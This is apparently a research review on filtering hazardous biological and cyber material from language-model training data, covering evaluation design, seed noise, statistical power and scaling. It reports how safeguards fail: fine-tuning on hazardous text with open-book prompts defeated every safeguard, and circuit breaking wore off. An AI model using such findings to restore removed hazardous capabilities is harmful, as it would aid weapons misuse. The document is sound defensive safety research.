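The averages combine very different results for different virus families. Among families with at least 20 test sequences, retroviruses accounted for about 77.5 percent of the increase in loss in the 3-billion-parameter model. The correlation on mutations fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the only family for which the researchers were confident of any fall. Retroviruses supplied 6 of the 31 viral datasets, and the published averages imply that they accounted for about 53 percent of the total fall in correlation. Without them, the average fall would be 0.072 instead of 0.124. The family that includes influenza supplied nine datasets, and its correlation fell by only 0.018.

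Retroviruses probably stand out because the unfiltered models predicted them best. In general, the better the unfiltered model predicted a viral family, the more the filter raised the loss on it. The filter did most of its damage on viruses that infect humans but are not on official lists of dangerous pathogens. A developer concerned about influenza could therefore see a large average effect from a filter that had hardly changed the model's predictions for influenza mutations.

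The effect of filtering also depended on the kind of laboratory measurement being predicted. In the two largest models, filtering worsened predictions of how well a viral protein functions more than predictions of how stable it is. A model may be able to learn much of what makes a protein stable from non-viral proteins.

Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, which limits confidence in the differences between sizes. They also caution that nobody has worked out how a change in any of these scores translates into biological risk.

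### Open-book tests

A closed-book test measures what a model has stored in its weights. In an open-book test, the prompt also contains relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues built a test that can be run both ways by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from biology papers in the hazardous collection. An expert should know the answer without help, and a non-expert should find the question hard without the abstract but trivial after reading it.

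Both the filtered models and the baseline did well when they could see the abstract. A low closed-book score therefore doesn't show that a model is unable to help with a hazardous task. The filtered models had learned to read and reason from the rest of their training data, and the prompt supplied the information the filter had removed.

The open-book condition in this test is very easy because the prompt includes the right passage, which makes the answer obvious. In a real project, a model would have to find the relevant papers, notice which details matter and combine them. A filtered model might do that worse than the baseline because it lacks background knowledge. An open-book test could measure this by giving both models a search tool and a long task and comparing their results.

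O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, which is applied to the finished model, did make models worse at using the passages. When they combined further training on hazardous text with an open-book prompt, every safeguard failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

A filtered model's ability to use supplied text can be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could offer everyone the same filtered model but give only trusted scientists access to a database of sensitive papers.

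### Scoring the model again after further training

Some studies score their models again after further training, because that training can restore knowledge that a filter kept out. A low first score can mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that something prevents the model from using it, and the second score helps show which.

Further training on harmless text can separate these explanations. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, and the filtered models' scores on biological threats did not rise. But circuit breaking on an unfiltered model quickly wore off, so that model still had the knowledge and had only been prevented from using it.

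Training a filtered model on the removed material measures how long the protection lasts, and the result again depends on the test. When Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest filtered model on the missing viral proteins, mutation-effect prediction returned to the unfiltered model's level with between a fifth and a half of the compute it took for loss to do so. A developer who tracked only loss would have overestimated how long the filter limited mutation-effect prediction, the more practical ability.

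The result also depends on the comparison model. In another test, Maiwald and colleagues trained their largest models to predict laboratory measurements, using only non-viral proteins. The filtered model's average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63 percent of its gap to the original unfiltered model. But the same training also improved the unfiltered model, which still led by 0.091, compared with about 0.116 before, so most of the gap remained. Comparison with the original unfiltered model shows how much ability the filtered model can regain. To measure how much of the filter's effect survives, both models need the same additional training, so that they still differ only in their original training data.

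### Cheap knowledge tests or realistic ones

The main argument for knowledge tests is that they work on the models researchers can afford to train. O'Brien and colleagues' models had no chat training and could not act as agents, so a practical test would mostly have measured those limitations. Multiple-choice questions also have known answers and produce a score within hours, so researchers can compare many filters.

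The argument against existing tests is that they leave open the most important question, which is whether models could help amateurs make biological weapons. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the tests that AI companies describe in their model documentation. Benchmarks were the most common type, and models quickly reached scores near the top. Epoch AI concluded that existing tests provide only limited information on this question, and that reducing the uncertainty may require harder tests.

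O'Brien's own view has moved in this direction. In 2025, he and his colleagues argued that giving a model a search tool would probably add little, because an attacker could use the tool directly. O'Brien (2026) considers that argument a mistake from a time when people mainly used models as chatbots. He can write code himself, but AI agents still help him a great deal by running his experiments around the clock. A test of knowledge would miss this help, because the agents supply labour more than facts. He worries that the 2025 paper gave "a too rosy picture" of filtering, and says that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe.

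One reader of O'Brien's posts argued that a model with good general knowledge of physics and chemistry might work out dangerous information that nobody had taught it, especially if a user described the goal without naming the weapon. Closed-book questions about known facts would not reveal this ability.

These objections weaken the evidence from a low knowledge score more than from a high one. If a filtered model still answers as many hazard questions as its baseline, the filter has probably failed, and an expensive practical test would add little. If the score falls sharply, the filter has prevented some learning. A realistic test is then worth the expense, because the model may still be useful to someone who supplies documents or needs help with the work.

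In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking abilities of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). O'Brien says the company filtered its training data, and thinks the results on its private benchmarks look weak. Running the new model through the 32-step network attack would show whether it gets less far than Kimi K3 did. To find out how much of any difference came from filtering, Moonshot would also have to test a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the filter.

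## Random variation between runs and how many runs are needed

Two models trained on the same data with the same settings will get different scores if their random seeds differ. A difference in score between models trained on differently filtered data is therefore evidence about the filters only if it is larger than chance would produce.

### Where the variation comes from

A model's hazard score would change if the researchers changed any of these:

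- the questions, because another set on the same subject would be slightly easier or harder for that model
- the seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the data
- the replacement text, because another draw from the same pool of documents would teach the model slightly different things
- the checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, because scores move up and down between checkpoints even near the end of a run

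An error bar on a test score usually covers only the uncertainty from the limited number of questions, since researchers can calculate this from one model's answers. Measuring how much the score varies with the random seed or the replacement text takes more training runs. Filtering studies differ in which of these sources of variation their error bars cover.

| Study | What the error bars cover | Training runs per filter |
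|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Repeated attacks on the same trained model | 1 |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Test sequences or laboratory datasets | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated |
| Roland and colleagues | Training runs | 3 below 2 billion parameters, 1 from there up |

A single pair of models can produce a very small p-value. Maiwald and colleagues found that their filtered model was slightly better than their unfiltered one at contact prediction on non-viral proteins, with a p-value below one in ten million. They calculated it from the change on each test protein, so it is strong evidence that the filtered model is better. It is weaker evidence that the filter caused the improvement, because another pair trained with new seeds might show a different change.

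### Error from the limited number of questions

Suppose a model would correctly answer a share p of all possible questions of some kind. Its score on N of them has a standard error of

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / N).

The standard error of a 35 percent accuracy on the 868 questions of WMDP's robust subset is √(0.35 × 0.65 / 868) = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points. The squared errors of two independent scores add up, so the standard error of their difference is √(1.6² + 1.6²), or about 2.3 points.

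The 0.8-point gap between O'Brien and colleagues' strong and weak filters on this subset is about a third of a standard error. The 95 percent interval runs from a 5.3-point advantage for the weak filter to a 3.7-point advantage for the strong one. The baseline scored 8.5 points above the strong filter's model, a gap of more than three and a half standard errors.

Chen and colleagues report a margin of 0.4 points on their WMDP scores but don't say what it measures. WMDP has at most 4,157 questions, so the standard error from the questions alone would be at least 0.7 points. The 0.4 probably measures something else, such as variation between repeated scorings of the same model.

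Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. The test would need about 27,000 questions for a 0.8-point gap between independent scores to be significant. Even that many might not be enough, because scores on longer tests don't always fluctuate less. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores on 30 tests fluctuated near the end of training. Scores on a 300-question sample of ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, fluctuated less than scores on a test of about 30,000 questions written by a language model.

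### Comparing answers question by question

The figure of 2.3 points treats the two scores as independent, but both models answered the same questions, and some questions are hard for both. Researchers can use this by counting only the questions on which the models differ. If one model alone is right on b questions and the other alone is right on c, the difference in accuracy is (b − c) / N, and its standard error is approximately

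standard error = √(b + c) / N.

The model with the strong filter answered 301 of the 868 questions correctly, and the one with the weak filter answered 294. If their answers were unrelated, exactly one of them would be right on about 390 questions, which gives the same standard error of 2.3 points for the difference as before. The error is smaller if the models agree more often.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, measured how far such agreement goes. They trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. At the end of training, models of the same size agreed on individual answers with a kappa of about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If O'Brien and colleagues' two filtered models agreed to the same degree about which questions they got right, they would differ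 on about 195 questions, and the standard error would fall from 2.3 to 1.6 points. The 0.8-point gap would still be only half a standard error. It would be significant only if the models differed on about ten questions or fewer.

Pairing the answers doesn't reduce the effect of the seed, because each model still comes from a single run. With several runs per filter, researchers can account for variation from both seeds and questions with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples of both and recalculates the difference each time. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) introduced a test of this kind for BERT, an early language model. In one comparison, the researchers also matched models by seed, using five seeds that each had a shorter and a longer training run.

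### How much scores vary between seeds

According to *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), the gain from one training dataset over another should be larger than the variation among models that differ only in their seed. The researchers measured this variation with ten models of 7 billion parameters, about the size of O'Brien and colleagues' models. A gap of one seed standard deviation is too small to attribute to the data, because two single runs on identical data will differ by more than that almost half the time.

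Most runs behave alike, but a few go badly wrong. Van der Wal and colleagues found two runs among 50 that scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their model size. Both were models with 410 million parameters, and in both the training loss had suddenly spiked. If a filtered model came from such a run, the filter would look more effective than it is, and a bad baseline run would hide a real effect. A study with three runs per filter can't use the two-standard-deviation cutoff to find bad runs. An extreme run also increases the standard deviation, so among five or fewer runs, none can be that far from their average. Checking the training loss for spikes works even with one run.

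Heineman and colleagues trained ten models with 1 billion parameters that differed only in their initial weights, and ten that differed only in the order of the data. Tests whose scores fluctuated a lot between the last checkpoints of one run also varied a lot between runs. This fluctuation accounted for 82 percent of the differences between tests in how much scores varied with the initial weights, and 86 percent of the differences in how much they varied with the data order. A developer can therefore identify noisy tests from the last checkpoints of a single run, without extra training.

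This shortcut ranks the tests, but it doesn't give the standard deviation between seeds in points. On ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, scores spanned 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints. If the scores were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 0.4 points. The standard deviation between seeds could be larger. The shortcut may also fail for models like O'Brien and colleagues', whose learning rate falls to zero at the end of training. Their last checkpoints are probably almost identical, however much scores vary between seeds.

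Newer evidence from fine-tuning suggests that the seed can cause more variation in scores than the limited number of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds, keeping the data and settings fixed. The model always wrote its most probable token, so all the variation came from training. This variation was roughly twice as large as the error usually quoted for the limited number of questions, and larger than differences the researchers had previously been reporting. They trained a small add-on to a finished model, so the ratio may be different for pretraining.

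O'Brien and colleagues' results also give some idea of the noise. The LAMBADA scores of their baseline and four filtered models ranged from 47 to 54 percent. The test has about 5,000 passages, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points, too small to explain a 7-point range. The baseline's score is 47.1 percent in one table and 51.9 in another, perhaps because of a different checkpoint or scoring setup. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, the same five models scored within 0.5 points of each other. Researchers therefore need to measure the noise separately for each test.

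On the robust subset, the four filtered models scored 35.4, 34.0, 35.3 and 36.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Some of this spread may come from real differences between the filters, and four models are too few for a precise estimate, but this standard deviation is the closest available guide to seed noise on these questions. The baseline scored 7.6 points above the four models' average, nearly seven times the standard deviation. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the effect of filtering, but it could easily explain the order of the four filters.

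### The number of runs a comparison needs

Suppose researchers train n models on each of two datasets and compare the average scores. If s is the seed standard deviation, the difference between the averages has a standard error of s × √(2 / n). To detect a true difference of d reliably, they need

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × s² / d².

The significance level sets z₁, which is 1.96 if the researchers accept a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The power, the chance of detecting a difference that does exist, sets z₂, which is 0.84 for 80 percent power. With a standard deviation of 1 point across seeds, detecting a 1-point effect takes 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² = 15.7, or about 16 runs on each dataset. Detecting a 3-point effect takes 15.7 / 9, or about 2 runs on each.

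The number of runs needed grows with the square of the noise. If s were 2 points, detecting a 1-point effect would take 63 runs on each dataset.

The formula is too optimistic for small numbers of runs because it assumes that the researchers already know s, when they usually have to estimate it from the same few runs. A t-test allows for this by requiring a larger difference. With two runs on each dataset, the difference has to exceed 4.30 estimated standard errors instead of 1.96, and the test would detect a 3-point effect only about 39 percent of the time. The table shows how many runs on each dataset are needed for 80 percent power when the true standard deviation is 1 point.

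| Effect sought | Formula | t-test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 16 | 17 |
| 2 points | 4 | 6 |
| 3 points | 2 | 4 |
| 5 points | 1 | 3 |

Estimates of s from a few runs are very unreliable. With three runs, the estimate can easily be anywhere from 0.23 to 1.73 times the true value. Heineman and colleagues found the same problem with checkpoints. On ARC Challenge, a standard deviation estimated from five checkpoints was within 20 percent of the value for all 30 only 44 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent of the time for 20 checkpoints. A team whose three runs happen to have similar scores will underestimate the noise and put too much trust in small differences.

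Three runs can still be enough when the effect is large. Roland and colleagues varied the initial weights, data order and other random steps between runs, and report 90 percent intervals for the average of three runs. In their test with half the training text labelled, the compute ratio on the forget domains was 0.85 ± 0.01 for filtering and 0.60 ± 0.01 for their own method, which stores each domain in a removable module. The difference of 0.25 is too large to be due to random variation between runs.

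At 5 billion parameters, their largest model size, the modular method did unexpectedly well on virology, which that version of the model was meant to keep. The team attributes this to the training settings and marked the value they would have expected with a dotted line on their graph. Chance is hard to rule out, however, because they did only one run at that size.

### Getting more from a limited number of runs

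Repeating large runs is expensive. Training models like those of O'Brien and colleagues 16 times on each of two datasets would take about 500,000 GPU hours. At the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume for similar chips, that would cost about $2 million. Even four runs on each dataset, enough to detect a 3-point effect if s is 1 point, would cost about $500,000.

A team that compares many filters can save money by repeating only the baseline. Ten baseline runs give a usable estimate of the seed standard deviation, s, and can serve as the comparison for every filter. If the team then trains one model per filter, the standard error of each comparison is s × √(1 + 1/10), or 1.05 s, instead of 1.41 s with a single baseline run. A filter's effect would be significant if it exceeded about 2.4 s. These figures hold only if filtered models vary as much as the baseline does. Some of the best-scoring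 filter's lead will still be due to chance.

Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints takes no extra training either. In Heineman and colleagues' experiments, this made comparisons between models more reliable on most tests. But it removes only the fluctuation between checkpoints. If a seed produced an unusually good model, all of that model's last checkpoints will probably score well.

A less noisy measure can also reduce the number of runs needed. Heineman and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss on the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. They then calculated the ratio of the spread in scores among 25 models trained on different data to the fluctuation in each model's score between checkpoints. With the new measure, this ratio rose from 9.8 to 35.9 on MMLU and from 6.6 to 44.8 on ARC Challenge. The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the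 square of such a ratio, so if variation between seeds fell as much, the MMLU comparison would need about a thirteenth as many runs. For a hazard filter, this would mean measuring the loss on the correct WMDP answers as well as counting how many the model gets right.

Repeating runs takes much less compute with small models. Heineman and colleagues trained all 20 of their 1-billion-parameter models in about 23,000 GPU hours, roughly one and a half times what O'Brien and colleagues used for a single run.

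## Whether small runs predict the effect on large models

A developer who can't afford to train a full-size model for every candidate filter can train small ones instead. These proxy runs are useful only if their results carry over to the model the developer plans to release. They may correctly predict how large a filter's effect will be but not which of several filters will work best, or the reverse. For example, if every filter's effect is three times as large on the large model, the small runs understate the effects but still rank the filters correctly.

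### The price of a full-size test

Training one of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 3.1 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, and the compute contract for all the project's pretraining runs came to $476,000. The usual estimate of training compute is

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens,

which gives 2.3 × 10^22 for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens. The actual figure is higher mainly because the team saved memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again when needed.

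Small models take far less compute to train because researchers usually shrink the training text along with the model. Rathi and Radford used about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model half the size took a quarter of the compute. By the formula above, a training run the size of O'Brien and colleagues' uses as much compute as training 57 of Rathi and Radford's largest models, or about 50,000 of their smallest.

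Building a filter takes little compute compared with training a model. The most thorough version of O'Brien and colleagues' pipeline used 2.6 × 10^20 operations, or 0.83 percent of a training run. About half of that was used by a language model to rewrite scientific papers as examples for the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues hope future work will establish how the effects of filtering change with scale, so that developers can estimate how well a filter will work on more capable models.

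### Three series in which the effect grows

Three teams trained filtered and unfiltered models at a range of sizes. In all three series, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models on the forget domain widened as the models grew.

| | Rathi and Radford | Roland and colleagues | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget domain | Medicine | Cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code | Viral proteins |
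| Parameters | 61 million to 1.8 billion | 50 million to 5 billion | 8 million to 3 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.2 to 36 billion | 1 to 100 billion | 315 billion at every size |
| Measure that worsened with size | Compute slowdown | Compute ratio | Loss and mutation-effect prediction |

The gap in loss between filtered and unfiltered models stayed small on the retain domain. In the protein models, it was no more than 0.008 on non-viral proteins at any model size.

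The protein series gives the clearest evidence that model size itself matters, because every model trained on the same number of tokens. In the other two series, larger models also trained on more text. Roland and colleagues kept each specialised domain at 0.25 percent of the data, so the smallest baseline trained on about 2.4 million tokens of cybersecurity text and the largest on about 250 million. The wider gap at 5 billion parameters could come from the model's size, the additional cybersecurity text, or both.

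Roland and colleagues also changed how they grouped training text partway up the series. Below 5 billion parameters, each update of a filtered model's weights used text from a single domain, while the baseline's updates mixed domains. At 5 billion, all the models used mixed updates. To test the effect, the team trained an unfiltered 200-million-parameter model with single-domain updates. It learned only as much specialised text as the usual baseline had after 76 percent of its training. For the two other methods the team tested this way, the compute ratio on the forget domains hardly changed, so the switch to mixed updates probably doesn't explain the widening gap. But it could easily distort a comparison between a small run and a large one.

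Results from Glarou and Jaggi only partly fit the trend. Their document filter had roughly the same effect at every model size. It raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.39 at 113 million parameters, 1.24 at 224 million, 1.37 at 521 million and 1.27 at about 1 billion. The effect of their token filter grew from 2.39 to 2.61 over the three smaller sizes. It reached 3.04 at the largest size, but there the filter removed 20 percent of the tokens instead of 15.

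Part of the disagreement may come from the unit of measurement. Suppose the baseline's loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, and a filter always adds 0.2 to the loss. For a small baseline with a loss of 3.0, the compute slowdown is (3.2 / 3.0)^20, or 3.6 times. For a larger baseline with a loss of 2.5, it is (2.7 / 2.5)^20, or 4.7 times. The slowdown grows even though the difference in loss stays at 0.2. The choice of unit can't explain the protein results, in which the difference in loss itself grew.

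### Why small models understate the effect

Roland and colleagues offer an explanation, which they describe as speculation. At first, a model lowers its loss on any text mostly by learning grammar, common words and other general features of language. It can learn these from the text that the filter keeps, so a small filtered model does almost as well on virology as a small baseline. A larger baseline has already learned the general features, so more of its progress on virology comes from learning virology itself, which the filtered model can't do.

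The protein models fit this account. As model size increased, the filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered models at predicting the effects of viral mutations (95 percent confidence interval, 13 to 60 percent), but nearly as much on non-viral proteins.

If this pattern continues, the slowdown should itself follow a power law. Suppose that with compute C the baseline's loss is A × C^(−α) and the filtered model's loss is B × C^(−β). Rathi and Radford found that β is smaller than α on medical text, meaning that filtered models improve more slowly. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the baseline's compute gives

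slowdown = (B / A)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α).

If the exponents were, for illustration, 0.05 for the baseline and 0.04 for the filtered models, the slowdown would grow as C^0.2. The largest of Rathi and Radford's runs used about 890 times as much compute as the smallest, so the slowdown would roughly quadruple across their series. A developer who measured the slowdown only at the smallest size could not predict this growth, because that requires both exponents, and estimating an exponent takes runs of at least two sizes.

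### Predicting which filter will win

A developer choosing between filters only needs to know how they rank. Most research on whether small models predict such rankings is about selecting good training data, not removing hazards. Teams that select data commonly compare their options using models of a single small size, and *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) examines whether that practice is sound.

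For *DataDecide* (2025), researchers trained models on 25 collections of text at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with up to 100 billion tokens. They saved more than 30,000 checkpoints, tested the models on ten tasks, and calculated how often the small models' results correctly predicted which collections would produce better models at the largest size.

Results on MMLU and ARC, both sets of exam questions, took much less compute to predict than results on HellaSwag. Some tests, such as SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations, were hard to predict at every size. The MMLU result is mildly encouraging for testing hazard filters on small models, since the WMDP questions have a similar format. But a filter can affect a small model's answers only if the model would otherwise have learned some of the hazardous material, and that material is much rarer than the general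 knowledge that MMLU covers.

A hit rate, the share of pairs that the small models put in the right order, also depends on how different the options are. Twenty-five collections form 300 pairs, and guessing would get about half of them right. Suppose that two datasets really differ by d points, that the order is the same at both sizes, and that scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of s. With one small run on each dataset, the chance of getting the order right is

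hit rate = Φ(d / (s × √2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference of two standard deviations gives a hit rate of 92 percent, one standard deviation gives 76 percent, and half a standard deviation gives 64 percent.

Collections of web text can differ a great deal, while two versions of a hazard filter may disagree about only a few percent of documents. Small runs that usually predict the better collection therefore won't necessarily predict the better filter. Models trained with O'Brien and colleagues' strong and weak filters differed by 0.8 points on WMDP's robust subset, where the seed noise is roughly 1.1 points. Even if the true difference were 0.8 points, a single pair of full-size runs would identify the better filter only about 70 percent of the time.

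Differences between filters can also grow with scale. Rathi and Radford trained some token classifiers on labels for individual tokens and others on labels for whole sentences or documents. The classifiers trained on coarser labels made slightly worse filters, and they fell further behind as the trained models grew towards 521 million parameters. In this case, small runs would have shown which filters were better but understated their advantage at larger scale.

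### Learning rates and other settings

The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, can also skew a comparison between datasets. If the chosen rate suits one dataset better than the other, that dataset may do better in small runs but lose its advantage once the developer tunes the rate for the full-size run.

The best rate also changes with model size. Roland and colleagues tried 12 combinations of learning rate and batch size (the amount of text per training step) at each of four sizes, from 50 million to 400 million parameters, with three seeds each. The best learning rate followed

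learning rate = 0.311 × N^(−0.308),

where N is the number of parameters. They used this formula for all their models, so the rate fell from 0.0013 at 50 million parameters to 0.00032 at 5 billion. The three largest sizes relied on extrapolation.

The team tuned these settings only on unfiltered baselines, then applied them to the filtered models. Any mismatch would slightly favour the baseline and exaggerate the filter's effect. This bias was probably tiny here, because the specialised domains made up only 1 percent of the data. A filter that removes 20 or 50 percent changes the mixture much more, so there is better reason to tune each run separately when comparing it with a lighter filter.

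Small runs may also not show that a training method works badly at scale. Rathi and Radford began with an optimizer called Muon but switched to the more common AdamW after finding that Muon left their models undertrained as they increased the compute. They then tuned the learning rate on narrow models and used scaling rules to transfer it to wider ones.

### A case in which the order reversed

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* that the quality filter that works best for a small model can be the wrong choice for a large one. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The lightest filter kept 50.4 percent of the tokens and the strictest, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1 percent. They trained models of several sizes on each version for varying lengths of time and measured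 loss on three other collections of text.

The unfiltered sample went from worst to best as compute increased, so a team that tested only the smallest model would have rejected the best option for larger ones. With 15 million parameters, the model trained on the unfiltered sample was still behind four of the five filtered versions after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes through the data. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered sample beat all five filtered versions after enough training, and it did so earlier in larger models.

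To test whether this would happen with more data, Mohri and colleagues used samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. For each combination of sample and model, they looked for the shortest training run in which the unfiltered sample beat the best result from RefinedWeb, a filter that keeps 13 percent of the text. They extrapolated from these runs to a full collection of 240 trillion tokens and predicted that training on it unfiltered could become better at about 10^30 operations. That is more than 30 million times the compute used in one of O'Brien and colleagues' runs.

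This reversal depends on a shortage of text. DCLM-Baseline left only about 14 million distinct tokens of the original 670 million, so a long training run repeated them thousands of times. O'Brien and colleagues' filters removed less than 10 percent of documents, leaving nearly as much text to train on. The result is weak evidence against hazard filters in general, but it suggests that a filter's harm to the retain domain could grow with scale if the filter removes a large share of scarce text.

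Where text is plentiful, stricter filters may instead work better as models grow. Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens their filter removed and trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each setting. Stricter filters lowered performance in every domain, but as the models grew, the strictly filtered ones came closer to the ideal of knowing little about medicine and much about other subjects. Their explanation is that a strict filter removes nearly all the medical text but leaves some of everything else, and a large enough model can learn the other subjects from what remains. A threshold that seems too strict in a proxy run may therefore be reasonable for the final model.

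### Whether large models will learn from what slips through

The trend towards stronger effects could also reverse. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility of a U-shaped curve, in which filtering works better as models grow, up to some size, and then starts to fail. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents the filter missed, or from a few examples that a user or search tool supplies later.

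One argument for a reversal is that larger training sets contain more hazardous text that the filter missed. If 0.1 percent of tokens are hazardous and a filter removes 98 percent of them, about 700,000 hazardous tokens would remain in a training set of 36 billion tokens, the size of Rathi and Radford's largest, and 200 million would remain in one of 10 trillion. Those 200 million are more than five times the number of hazardous tokens in the smaller set before filtering, and two thirds of the number of tokens O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attempt to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. However, much of the remaining text would repeat the same facts, and it would be scattered among trillions of other tokens rather than concentrated as it is in fine-tuning.

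Large models can also learn from very poor text. Mohri and colleagues shuffled the words within web documents and added these documents to their sample. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these additions than without them, while a model with 15 million did worse. They suggest that a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still places "France" near "Paris". Fragments of hazardous documents might likewise teach a large model connections that a small one would miss. But the experiment measured loss on general text, and a model can learn which words belong together without learning a laboratory procedure.

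Fine-tuning experiments give mixed evidence on whether larger filtered models need less hazardous text to recover the performance lost to filtering. Glarou and Jaggi's document-filtered models needed about 130,000 tokens of medical papers to match the baseline's loss at 113 million parameters and about 100,000 at 1 billion, though much of what they learned may have been style. Maiwald and colleagues found no such decrease. Their published compute figures imply that regaining the lost performance on one group of viral proteins took 0.3 to 0.5 billion tokens at 150 million parameters, 1.1 to 1.2 billion at 650 million, and 0.8 to 1.3 billion at 3 billion.

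Roland and colleagues trained every filtered model on the same sample of about 0.5 million tokens from each missing domain, repeating it up to 200 times. The small models regained much of the baseline's ability, and the large ones regained less. The team expected this, because the sample was about a fifth the size of the smallest baseline's training data on the subject and only 0.2 percent the size of the largest's. So the large models did not reconstruct a field from a small sample, at least as measured by loss.

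The three series are also evidence against an early reversal, because the gap widened even though the filtering was imperfect. Rathi and Radford's classifiers made errors, and Roland and colleagues left their general web text unfiltered, so it probably still contained some material on the forget domains. No one has varied the amount of missed text and the model size together over a wide range. When Roland and colleagues left half the training text unlabelled, the filter lost most of its effect, but they tried this only at 400 million parameters.

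Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still be useful after a reversal. A model that lacks ready knowledge of a subject would have to reason about it at length, which gives a monitoring system more text in which to spot a dangerous request. This helps only when the developer runs the model, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the monitor.

### The distance to the largest models

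The table gives the estimated compute of each study's largest run, at six operations per parameter per token. The last row is for a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Largest run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | 36 billion | 4 × 10^20 |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | 100 billion | 3 × 10^21 |
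| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | 315 billion | 6 × 10^21 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2 × 10^22 |
| Hypothetical large model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1 × 10^26 |

The hypothetical model would take about 40,000 times as much compute as the largest language model in the three series, and about 5,000 times as much as one of O'Brien and colleagues' models. Their models are all the same size, so they can't show a trend with scale. Roland and colleagues say they have not checked whether their trends continue at the scale of leading models. Rathi and Radford call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

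Over such a distance, small errors in the slopes cause large errors in the forecast. Rathi and Radford's document filter caused a slowdown of about 30 times at 1.8 billion parameters. With the invented exponents of 0.05 for the baseline and 0.04 for the filtered models, the hypothetical model's slowdown would be about 370 times. If the filtered models' exponent were 0.045 instead, the slowdown would be about 106 times. Both forecasts assume the lines stay straight, so neither allows for a reversal.

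## Do more accurate classifiers make better hazard filters?

Several teams have trained models on data filtered by classifiers of varying accuracy, then compared the models. More accurate classifiers generally made better filters when every filter removed the same amount of text. When the amounts differed, F1 was a poor guide to which filter was better. F1 counts harmless text removed and hazardous text missed equally, but a model's hazardous knowledge depends mainly on the hazardous text missed.

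### The best classifier and the weakest filter

Chen and colleagues tried several ways of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Classifier | How it decides | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Learns from labelled harmful and harmless text | A small language model |
| Prompted | Checks text against written rules about harmful content | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
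| Holdout loss | Flags text that a model specialised in harmful documents predicts much better than an ordinary model does | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| FastText | Weighs single words and word pairs | A very small learned model |
| Named entities | Measures how densely a document mentions names on a list | Text matching |

The prompted classifier had the highest F1 (0.96) on the team's test set of model-written exam answers, followed by the fine-tuned classifier (0.94). The team did not score the list of names.

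Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on all the training data would have taken too much compute, so every filter used the fine-tuned classifier for the full dataset. The team tested this classifier alone, with the list of names, and with the prompted classifier as a second step. They trained models at several filter thresholds and plotted each model's hazard score, corrected for chance, against its score on harmless chemistry and biology.

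Adding the list of names did not consistently improve the results, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most of the documents the list would have flagged. The two-step filter contained the classifier with the highest F1, but it did worse than both of the others, and the hazard score rose slightly.

### Why the second step may have failed

Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ from their test documents. An exam answer states a hazardous fact directly, while a web page may surround it with other material. They also suspect that harm is hard to define in a prompt and easier for a classifier to learn from labelled examples.

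The two-step filter probably also removed less text. If the prompted classifier reread only what the fine-tuned one had flagged, it could only return documents to the training data, not remove more. The team doesn't report how much text each filter removed.

Returning documents to the training data would explain the result only if many of them mattered. The prompted classifier's F1 of 0.96 implies a recall of at least 0.96 / (2 − 0.96), or 92 percent, on the test documents. With the same recall on real documents, it would have returned at most about 8 percent of the hazardous ones, probably too few to cancel the filter's effect. Either its recall was much lower on real documents, as the team suspects, or it returned documents that were harmless by its rules but still helped the model answer WMDP questions. The second possibility is plausible because some of those questions are close to textbook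 material.

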